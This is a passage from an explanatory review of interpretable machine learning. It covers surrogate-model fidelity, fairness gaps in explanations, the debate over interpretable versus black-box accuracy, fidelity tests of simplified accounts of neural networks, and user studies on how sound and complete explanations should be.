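Perfect fidelity is sometimes possible if the rewritten model can be any size. Many of the best models for tabular data are ensembles, which combine the answers of hundreds of decision trees. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn any such ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every input. That tree can still be far too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

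A 2022 benchmark measured how much performance is lost on 90 two-class data sets when readable models are kept very small. Each model could have at most seven elements, meaning end points in a tree, rules in a list or weights in a linear model. On each data set, the researchers compared the best of these models with the best black box, which could be a neural network, a random forest (a kind of tree ensemble), a support vector machine (a classifier that can draw curved boundaries) or a very large tree or rule set.

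The black box outperformed the small models on 62 of the 90 data sets. The margin was small on most data sets and very large on a few, and on a few others the small models won by a wide margin. The average margin is therefore a poor guide to any particular data set. The small models tended to fall further behind where no straight line could separate the two classes, and less far behind where much of the data was noise.

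The same researchers also trained seven-element surrogates on the black box's predictions. On average, these were slightly more accurate than seven-element models trained directly on the data, as TREPAN's trees had been. The advantage came from the data sets on which the black box was better to begin with. The comparison slightly favoured the surrogates, because the researchers picked the best surrogate and the best directly trained model by their results on the test data, and they had five kinds of surrogate to choose from but only three kinds of directly trained model.

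*ReasonX* (2026) explains a tree ensemble with a surrogate tree that uses at most three questions per case, and the two agree on 92.1% of unseen cases. Deeper trees would agree more often but would produce longer rules. The ensemble was 85.1% accurate, 4.9 percentage points more than a three-question tree trained on the data (80.2%).

For image classifiers, high fidelity has required very large rule sets. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) describes a method that finds a rule for each training example, then keeps enough of these rules to cover all the examples. On small medical and social data sets, it produced short, faithful rule sets. For predicting divorce, an average of 2.4 rules reproduced a support vector machine's predictions with over 99% fidelity. For a network that detects cracks in photographs of buildings, fidelity was also over 99%, but the rule sets averaged 1,104 rules with about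 14 conditions each. That is more than 15,000 conditions in total, most of which test whether a single pixel is brighter or darker than some value.

Nobody can read such a rule set as an account of the whole network. But a building inspector who asks about one photograph needs only the rule that applies to it, and 14 conditions on marked pixels are manageable. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that a surrogate of a given size can be more faithful if it covers fewer inputs.

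Even local surrogates can become less faithful as the black box becomes more complex. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares three kinds of local surrogate on networks with more and more layers. The fidelity of linear surrogates, the usual choice in LIME, fell fastest. Ordinary trees kept up until the networks had two or three layers, after which their fidelity levelled off or declined. Neural decision trees, which can send a case partly down both branches of a split, stayed faithful throughout. But readers can no longer follow one path to one answer, so part of that fidelity comes from giving up the simplicity that was the reason for using a surrogate.

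### Surrogates that fit some people worse than others

A surrogate's errors may fall mostly on one group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, checked for this in four data sets on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network and a simpler model on each, explained both with two local and two global methods, and compared the explanations' fidelity between groups defined by sex or race.

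The largest gaps appeared when LIME explained neural networks. Fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points on the income data. On the bar exam data, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average for all students. A small tree used as a global surrogate for the bar exam network was also less faithful for the worst-served group, by 11.5 points compared with the average. On the intensive care and reoffending data, LIME's fidelity gaps between groups were below 3 points.

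These figures depend partly on the model's cut-off between yes and no. The gap between men and women on the income data shrinks from 20.6 points to 3 under a measure that ignores the cut-off. But people affected by the model's decisions get a yes or a no, so the larger figure is closer to what they would experience.

Balagopalan and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. On the intensive care data, local explanations that used fewer inputs had larger gaps between the sexes, though the pattern was less regular for global surrogates. Similar trends appeared on other data sets, so shortening an explanation can harm some groups more than others.

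The gaps between groups were hard to reduce. Retraining LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the cases they had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets. Balancing the groups in the training data did little to reduce them for the small trees, and in one case made the gap much larger. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the minority, so a developer cannot assume which group to check. In a simulation of people using the explanations to make decisions, larger gaps led to larger differences between groups in decision accuracy.

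A surrogate can have equal fidelity for two groups and still misrepresent a model's fairness because, as Balagopalan and colleagues proved, the direction of its errors matters. The difference in approval rates between the groups is the same in the surrogate as in the model only if the surrogate's errors shift both groups' rates by the same amount. The income rule's fidelity is almost equal for higher-income and lower-income applicants (87% and 85%), but its errors all favour the higher-income group and count against the lower-income one. The lender's model approves 52 of 60 higher-income applicants and 6 of 40 lower-income ones, a difference of about 72 percentage points. The income rule approves all of the first group and none of the second, a difference of 100 points.

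Surrogates can also make an unfair model look fair. The fairness of explanations has become a research area of its own since 2022. In their survey of the area, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that equal technical quality is not enough, because some groups may be less able to understand the explanations or act on them.

### Rudin's case for replacing the black box

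Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should not use surrogates at all, because a surrogate simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. The theorems on description length support this premise. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which. The user therefore cannot trust any particular explanation, so it gives no good reason to trust the black box. Rudin recommends using an interpretable model instead, one simple enough for people to follow directly, like the three-rule model that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

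The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS by fitting a linear model to its scores. Race had an effect in the linear model even after allowing for age and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so race may have had an effect only because the linear model fitted age and criminal history poorly. If so, ProPublica mistook a feature of its surrogate for a feature of COMPAS.

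Rudin also argues that the complexity of a black box causes errors that no explanation would fix. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or more entries that COMPAS needs for each person, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but some may not know that the score omits it. With a readable model, they could see the omission.

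The argument is strongest against surrogates presented as covering every case. It does not apply to explanations that are incomplete but true, such as the statement about income and debt in the lender's case. It is also weaker where users know which parts of a surrogate are unreliable. TREPAN, for example, estimates fidelity separately for each branch as it builds the tree. If a developer printed those estimates next to the answers, a reader could see that one branch matches the network 99% of the time and another only 70%.

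Engineers, too, can use a surrogate that is sometimes wrong, because they can check it against the black box, which a defendant or loan applicant usually cannot do. Rudin's argument is about high-stakes decisions, and it is most persuasive when applied to the people subject to them.

### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

Replacing a black box with a much less accurate interpretable model would lead to more wrong diagnoses or bad loans. Rudin calls it a myth that this loss of accuracy is inevitable, at least for tabular data with meaningful inputs.

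The best-known example comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, a US credit scoring company. FICO supplied data on loan applicants and asked entrants to explain black-box models that predicted default, because it assumed that no interpretable model would be accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a tree with seven end points is right about 72% of the time on these data, compared with 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network and 72.3% for an ensemble of boosted trees. The program that found the tree took about eight seconds.

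One explanation for such results is noise. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness. When outcomes are noisy, a complex model easily fits chance patterns in the training data, so its extra flexibility helps little on new cases, and many different models are about equally accurate. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) investigates when these will include a simple model. The argument is that if every complex model has a simple one close to it, a large and varied set of good models should include several simple ones.

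Equally accurate models can work very differently. On the FICO data, boosted trees relied most on an external risk estimate, while a simple linear model relied most on how much of their available credit people had used. A lender that switched from one to the other might make just as many mistakes but refuse different people. So a small tree's accuracy is not evidence that the black box works the same way, as Zhou points out.

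Broader comparisons partly support Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand, published more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which ensembles were more accurate than small trees and rule lists, but the loss from choosing an interpretable model was limited.

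Generalized additive models calculate a separate score for each input, which a reader can view as a curve, and add the scores up. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The strongest evidence on the other side is a larger benchmark, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). *TabArena* selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates, rejecting those with errors or without a real prediction task, and tuned 16 kinds of model on them. On average, the best method on each data set had 31.4% less error than linear models, 15% less than explainable boosting machines (a leading type of generalized additive model) and 7.8% less than CatBoost, a popular ensemble of trees.

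The differences are smaller than these percentages suggest. Suppose an explainable boosting machine, given one person who will default and one who will not, assigns the defaulter the higher risk 80% of the time. On a data set with exactly the average gaps, the best method would do so 83% of the time, CatBoost about 82% and a linear model about 75%. The best method also varies between data sets, so no single black box matches the best result everywhere.

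TabArena contradicts the stronger statement by Rudin and colleagues that black boxes have no performance advantage over interpretable models. On typical tabular data, black boxes usually have a small advantage over the best additive models and a clear one over linear models. TabArena did not include small trees or rule lists, but the 2022 benchmark suggests that models of that size lose little performance on most data sets and a great deal on a few.

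Rudin objects that benchmarks of this kind keep the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Much larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them, and in the end the most accurate models were simple. The argument is plausible, but it rests on one team's experience, and benchmarks with fixed data cannot test it.

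The models called "interpretable" in this dispute also vary widely in how simple they are. A tree with seven end points fits on a card. An additive model with 200 inputs has 200 curves, each easy to read, but few people could work out a prediction from them by hand. The additive models come closest to the accuracy of black boxes, so the two sides would disagree less if they said how simple they want the model to be.

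No one can reliably predict which interpretable model will do well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 data sets. For predicting numbers, explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a short formula were consistently the best. For classification, the ranking changed from one data set to the next, and the properties of the data did not predict which method would do best. Methods that search for the smallest good model took much longer to train. An organisation that tries one small tree, finds it inaccurate and goes back to a black box may have missed a more accurate interpretable model.

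Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features. Rudin accepts that deep networks are much more accurate at computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into them. For most image and text tasks, no small tree or rule list is as accurate as a network, so people have to choose between an incomplete explanation of the network and a model that makes more mistakes.

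## Tests of simplified accounts of what happens inside a neural network

A surrogate tree imitates a network's outputs, so it can match them while working quite differently from the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid this problem by studying the network's own computation. They still have to simplify it, because even a small language model produces thousands of numbers for every word it processes.

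Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP then transforms each token's list separately. An attention head compares lists called queries and keys. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information the head copies from that token.

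One way to make these lists readable is to use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they vary most, and keep only those. Clustering sorts the lists into groups and replaces each list with its group's average, so that researchers can describe the network group by group. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions, in the hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. Researchers can then put the simplified lists back into the network, run it and measure its fidelity to the original.

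### Matching brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified model that works on familiar inputs also works on unfamiliar ones in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The test was to predict the type of a closing bracket that came at least 10 positions after its opening bracket.

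Plots of the network's activity in a few dimensions suggested a simple algorithm in which the first layer computes each position's nesting depth and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. To test how well such a simplified view predicts the network's behavior, Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in the second layer, using 1,000 training sequences to find the main directions and clusters. They then compared the simplified and original networks on new sequences.

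A simplified network that kept four of the original's 32 dimensions agreed with the original almost 100% of the time when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Simplifying the network by clustering produced the same kind of gap. On sequences nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

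The strongest directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Those features were usually enough for familiar patterns, but new patterns required finer distinctions that the simplification had discarded. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same problem in a simpler network that computed one easy and one hard feature. Keeping two dimensions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. The amount of variation along a direction is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

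### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the transformers on Java functions, then simplified them by reducing the dimensions of one attention head at a time. Where the original network predicted the character correctly, the simplified network agreed with it more often in new Java functions than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification (p ≤ 0.005), although the test used only three trained networks.

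The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords and largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

Unfamiliar inputs did not always cause a gap. There was none on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Friedman and colleagues also tested networks that translated short instructions into commands. They found no gap when a verb that the network had seen only on its own appeared in new combinations, and a small gap when the commands were longer than in training.

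### When the simplified network does better

An attention head normally takes information from many tokens. Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that takes information only from the best-matching token. It requires no data to set up, and it reproduced the bracket network well on familiar and new patterns, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original network. The original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most weight and still failed, apparently because it gave too much weight to other tokens.

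This error misleads in the opposite direction. Someone who studied the network in a few dimensions would underestimate it, expecting it to fail on inputs it can handle, while someone who studied the best-match version would expect it to succeed where it fails. Underestimating a network is worse when checking it for a dangerous ability, and overestimating it is worse when deciding whether to rely on it.

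The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suggested that simplifying a whole circuit, the connected parts that carry out a task, might cause larger differences.

### Readable substitutes in larger models

Later work replaces many parts of a network at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a readable substitute for all the MLPs in an 18-layer Anthropic language model. The substitute was a transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input using sparse features. It had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active for each token. With the substitute in place, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

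That figure probably understates fidelity on ordinary text, because the researchers chose prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% for a similar substitute model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a small model on a narrow set of prompts. The models and transcoders also differ, but a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on.

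Small errors in separate layers can add up. The Anthropic substitute had an average reconstruction error of only 11.5%, yet it changed half the predictions, partly because errors in early layers affect the input to later ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes the same risk in an image generator and therefore tests its substitutes by replacing all 32 MLPs at once.

Language models also predict text less well when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces their original activity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this replacement increased prediction loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats per token in nine models, equivalent to a fall of 8% to 21% in the geometric average probability given to the correct next token. Handling the strongest direction separately reduced the added loss by 44% in one model but by less than 11% in the other eight.

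A simplified replacement for part of a network can reproduce its internal values accurately without reproducing its behaviour well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested transcoders against a simpler method that keeps only a network's most active neurons and applies a small learned correction. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, but the corrected neurons matched the model's final predictions more closely. Some of what transcoders capture therefore seems to have little effect on behaviour. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) similarly reports that removing one training objective left reconstruction error very low but made the outputs diverge further from the original model's.

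Shabalin and Piotrowski also retrained their transcoders from a different random start. Roughly 30% of the features reappeared in a dictionary of about 32,000. About 2% reappeared in a dictionary of one million, though these accounted for 14% of feature activity. So two researchers could describe the same network with largely different features. Transcoders still have an advantage over single neurons for specific concepts. In 75.6% of cases, they had a feature that responded to the right two-word phrase, while single neurons almost never did.

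### What circuit graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues also draw graphs of how features led to the output on one prompt. For these graphs, they add corrections that make the substitute's output on that prompt match the original's exactly, so this match is not evidence that the graph is right. They instead tested the graphs by changing features in the substitute and making the corresponding changes in the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers.

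The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. For one prompt about an acronym, they scored graphs of different sizes on how much of the important influence each accounted for. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70 and one with 27 scored 0.58.

The graphs also take attention as given, so they don't show why the model attends to a particular word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about "Aunt Sally", the graph traced the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but not to the match between the two uses of "Aunt" that probably led the model there. Friedman and colleagues found the largest gap on this kind of copying.

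Other researchers look for a small circuit that can do a task when the rest of the network is disabled. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores such circuits on a scale where 0 is the fully disabled network and 1 is the intact one. With one discovery method, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 on the same kind of data used to find them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that fidelity scores can also be higher for the worse of two circuits. Among the pairs ranked wrongly in one setting, the circuit with the higher fidelity score performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on new data.

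### Ordinary inputs and unusual ones

An explanation with high fidelity on ordinary inputs may have low fidelity on unusual ones. The income rule matches the lender's model on 86 of 100 applicants. Suppose the lender advertised to people with guarantors, and lower-income applicants with guarantors rose from 6% to 50% of the total while the other groups shrank in proportion. Fidelity would fall to about 46%, even though neither the model nor the rule had changed.

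Even very large explanations can fail on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a message full of scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. For the scrambled words, their graph of the model's computation consisted almost entirely of unexplained error, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. They also acknowledge that a substitute model with no error on its training data might compute a different function on other inputs.

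*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happens. Unusual inputs can produce activity along directions that were unimportant in the data used to train the dictionary. In a small test network, reconstruction error rose steadily as the inputs became less like the training data. In GPT-2, the researchers examined three features that contributed to the prediction "American". The original dictionary made these features appear to favour unrelated words over nationalities, but after the researchers adjusted the dictionary to the new inputs, the same features favoured nationalities.

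The adjustment takes seconds. On prompts designed to elicit false statements, it cut the added prediction loss for a GPT-2 transcoder from 0.047 to 0.001, but for the larger Pythia-1.4B the loss fell only from 0.035 to 0.028. The method needs about 2,000 samples of activity on the new inputs, so developers can use it only for unusual inputs they already know about. The sparse autoencoders tested in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) failed even on familiar features when they appeared in combinations withheld from training.

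### Networks trained to be sparse

Developers can train a network to be easier to understand instead of simplifying a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a network's weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the networks on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with similar prediction loss. The circuit that determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections.

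For a fixed number of weights, sparser networks were less capable. Sparse networks took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to match an ordinary network, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. On tabular data, a readable model is often nearly as accurate as a less readable one, but for language the gap is still enormous.

Sparse networks are still useful for research. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. In preliminary work, Gao and colleagues linked sparse networks to ordinary ones and used features from the sparse networks to change the ordinary networks' predictions.

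### Better classifiers and less simple explanations

A 2025 study by Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, examined whether better models have less simple explanations even when nobody forces them to be sparse. They used 24 versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, and explanations that give each word a weight. They measured simplicity by entropy:

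$$S = -\sum_i w_i \log_2 w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the total weight on word $i$. Lower entropy means a simpler explanation. An explanation with all its weight on one word has an entropy of 0, while one that spreads its weight evenly over four words has an entropy of 2.

| Data set | How much higher the best classifier's entropy was than the worst's (Cohen's d) | Average correlation between entropy and the probability given to the label, where significant |
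|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.71 | −0.24 |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.58 | −0.30 |

The best classifier had more complex explanations on all four data sets. Measured by Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations, the difference was small on hate speech and medium to fairly large on the other data sets. The pattern across individual texts was less consistent. Higher probabilities went with more complex explanations on SST2 but with simpler ones on the other data sets.

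*Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, the abstract of the same study, calls the result a trade-off between performance and simplicity, but comparing the best and worst classifiers establishes only a correlation. The classifiers also differed in size, which could affect both performance and simplicity. The researchers did not test the effect of simplifying one classifier's explanations, and shortening an explanation does not change the classifier's accuracy anyway. Their advice to avoid optimising explanations for simplicity therefore goes beyond this result.

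### What would count as a fair test

A fair test would compare the simplified account with the original network on inputs that were not used to build the account, including the unusual kinds it is meant to cover. The test should report agreement separately for inputs the network gets wrong, because agreement was lower on those inputs in the code experiment.

A test of a simplified account should simultaneously replace every part of the network that the account claims to explain, because errors build up across layers. It should also include a simpler alternative, such as the most active neurons with a small correction, to show whether the more elaborate account adds anything. Changing part of the network and checking for the predicted effect can then show whether the account describes the mechanism correctly or only reproduces the output.

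Gao and colleagues came close to this standard with a circuit that controls whether the network closes one bracket or two at the end of a Python list. They found that the circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the network close too few brackets, while unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both predictions were correct for the sparse network, and the long-list failure also occurred in ordinary networks of similar capability.

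## Experiments that varied how truthful and how complete an explanation was

Testing an explanation against the model can reveal errors, but only experiments with people can show whether those errors harm readers. Designers often assume that they do. *X-SYS* (2026), a blueprint for software that presents explanations, warns that oversimplified ones can erode trust. The claim that simplification backfires rests largely on a 2013 study in which Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the soundness (truthfulness) and completeness of explanations. The study had only 17 participants, and its results were more favorable to simple explanations than the claim suggests.

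### One recommender, four explanations

Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender from the listening histories of about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm. Each participant named five artists. The system found the 15 listeners with the most similar taste and picked 20 other artists that those listeners often played. A set of 100 decision trees then predicted which of those artists' songs the participant would like, and the system recommended the eight songs with the most certain predictions.

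The participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to their songs and received explanations on paper. The researchers varied soundness by changing the sheet that explained the choice of song. Two groups saw four of the system's own 100 trees. Another group saw one tree that imitated all 100, a surrogate much like TREPAN's. The last group saw a stump, a surrogate with a single test, such as whether the song's danceability fell within a certain range. The researchers varied completeness by changing how much of the rest of the system they described.

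| Group | People | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | System's certainty | Flow chart of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | Four of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Middle | 5 | One imitation tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| Narrow | 4 | Four of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Stump | 4 | One-question imitation | 15 | Yes | Yes |

No group received an explanation with both the lowest soundness and the lowest completeness, although the one-sentence explanations in commercial apps are often low in both. The stump group saw a nearly complete explanation of the system that described one step falsely. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about very short explanations shown on their own.

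### What the participants understood

After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it, and they answered a questionnaire at the end. Their score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. They earned credit for naming a feature the system used, or for saying that the artist came from similar listeners or that a combination of features had decided the song. They lost credit for naming a feature the system did not use, or for describing the choice as a single path through one tree.

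The full group had three of the four highest scores, including the highest, 8.4. The stump group had the second-best average. The narrow group's scores were among the worst, and most of the middle group scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the full explanation to overload people and the middle one to be the best compromise.

The scoring may explain part of the middle group's poor results. Someone who read the imitation tree correctly but took it for the real system would have lost credit for describing it. That is fair, because the belief was false, but it means someone could score low because they had correctly understood an unsound explanation.

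More complete explanations seem to have helped participants understand the system. Participants in the two groups with the most complete explanations averaged 5.5 mentions of features the system used and 4.6 of features it did not, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other two groups. The flow chart was probably the most useful addition, since half of the people who referred to it described the choice of artists correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. The certainty figure seems to have added nothing, since only two people mentioned it, once each.

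Soundness had drawbacks. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times, against 3.3 for everyone else. They were no better at naming the right features, and fewer of them understood how the system chose artists. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the complicated trees drew attention away from the other sheets. As evidence, they report that people who saw the real trees looked at the flow chart an average of 0.8 times, against 1.4 in the stump group.

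This evidence is weak because the narrow group saw the real trees but never received the flow chart. If the average of 0.8 includes the four people in that group, the full group must have looked at the chart about 1.6 times each, slightly more than the stump group. The finding about artists has the same problem, because everyone with the least sound explanation had the flow chart, but only half of those with the most sound one did.

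Only two comparisons change a single factor. The full and stump groups differed only in soundness, and the full and narrow groups only in completeness. The full group understood the system better in both comparisons, but reducing completeness lowered understanding more than reducing soundness did. Kulesza and colleagues reasonably conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, though this depends on how far they reduced each.

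### Low trust and good value in the stump group

To measure trust, Kulesza and colleagues asked participants to rate whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included all the important information, then added the two ratings. The three lowest totals were all in the stump group. One member of that group did not understand why the explanation repeatedly included loudness but never energy. Most of the full group rated their explanations highly.

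These ratings measure only trust in the explanations; later experiments have examined trust in the recommender itself. The people who doubted the stump were right to, because it misdescribed how the system chose songs, but they were wrong to think that the explanations also left a lot out. Kulesza and colleagues worry that such users will ignore an explanation altogether, which would be harmful if they also ignored its true parts. But the stump group had the second-best understanding, so its members evidently learned something from the sheets they distrusted.

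The stump group also had the most favourable view of costs and benefits, with a balance more than three times as positive as that of the middle and narrow groups. The researchers measured benefits by asking whether the time would be worth it if the recommendations improved, and whether participants would spend as long learning about other recommenders. For costs, they added up ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The study's abstract mentions more mental demand when soundness was very low. The two findings can both be true because mental demand is only one of the three costs, but someone who read only the abstract would not expect the stump group to have the most favourable balance.

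Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are both sound and complete, but advise designers to give up some soundness rather than completeness if users find such explanations too much work. That is sensible for a music service, where a false belief about loudness does the listener little harm. But the lender could follow this advice by showing applicants the income rule alongside a full description of how it collects and checks their data, and the rule would still mislead lower-income applicants with guarantors.

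### What groups of four can show

Kulesza and colleagues call their study qualitative and report no tests of statistical significance. A rough calculation shows how much chance alone could do. There are 680 ways to pick three people out of 17, and four of them fall entirely within a given group of four. If the explanations made no difference, the chance that some group would hold all three of the lowest trust scores is

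$$\frac{4 + 4 + 4 + 10}{680} \approx 3\%$$

where the 10 is for the middle group, which had five members. By a similar calculation, some group would take at least three of the top four places for understanding about 12% of the time.

So the trust result is suggestive, and the ranking for understanding is weaker evidence. Both are weaker than these percentages imply, because the researchers compared the groups on many measures and some striking patterns were likely to appear by chance. In a group of four, one unusual person can also change the average a lot.

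The most solid finding, which doesn't depend on comparing groups, is that all 17 participants at some point assumed the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. They did so even though they all had a complete list of the features it could use. One participant read the list several times and still asked whether the system used the lyrics.

Two related studies by members of the same team looked at debugging, which here means correcting a system that has learned the wrong preferences. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used an adjustable internet radio station for five days. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the system chose songs. Those with the extra lesson understood the system significantly better, both straight afterwards and five days later, and did not report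 significantly more mental effort. The others' understanding did not improve with use, but their average rating of it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the better-informed group's.

That is a reason not to give people only a shallow explanation, since they may not notice what they lack. The benefits for debugging were less clear. How well people understood the system did not predict their satisfaction with its playlists. People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to think the effort was worthwhile, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers.

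The other study, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (2015), tested a system that explained each prediction and let users correct the explanation. It reported that the system increased people's understanding by 52% and let them correct mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people with a traditional learning system. The comparison shows the value of explanations that users can act on, but not how simple those explanations can be.

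### True explanations that people read too much into

The participants who imagined that the recommender used lyrics had added something to a true statement. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of error in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They explained two models that predicted the risk of disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index: a decision tree and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Both models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was true, so any misunderstanding had to come from what the explanations left out.

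Each participant saw four kinds of explanation of one model:

- importance scores for the measurements
- a map of how one patient's prediction would change as two of the measurements changed
- a counterfactual
- the whole model, as a tree diagram or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. Importance scores, for example, show which measurement matters most to the model, but not whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk, because they do not include the direction of an effect.

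The table shows how often people answered correctly. The figures marked "about" are estimates derived from the regression results that Xuan and colleagues published.

| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance scores | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

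Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to misread the explanations they understand best. For example, participants rated the map and the importance scores easiest to understand and did well on questions about what these explanations stated, but then mostly drew conclusions that the explanations did not support.

The whole model fits this pattern less well, because people found it hard and did poorly on what it stated, yet read too much into it about as often as into the two easy explanations. Only counterfactuals stood out, and their 39% is not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. Each explanation also had only one statement of each kind, so the differences may reflect how particular statements were worded. The safer conclusion is that people over-read every kind of explanation, and that making one easier to understand does not prevent this. People who did better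 on what the explanations stated did no better on what the explanations left open.

Comparing the two models gives some support to the idea that apparent simplicity misleads people. Participants understood what the explanations stated about equally well for both models, but they were significantly worse at recognising the explanations' limits when the model was the decision tree.

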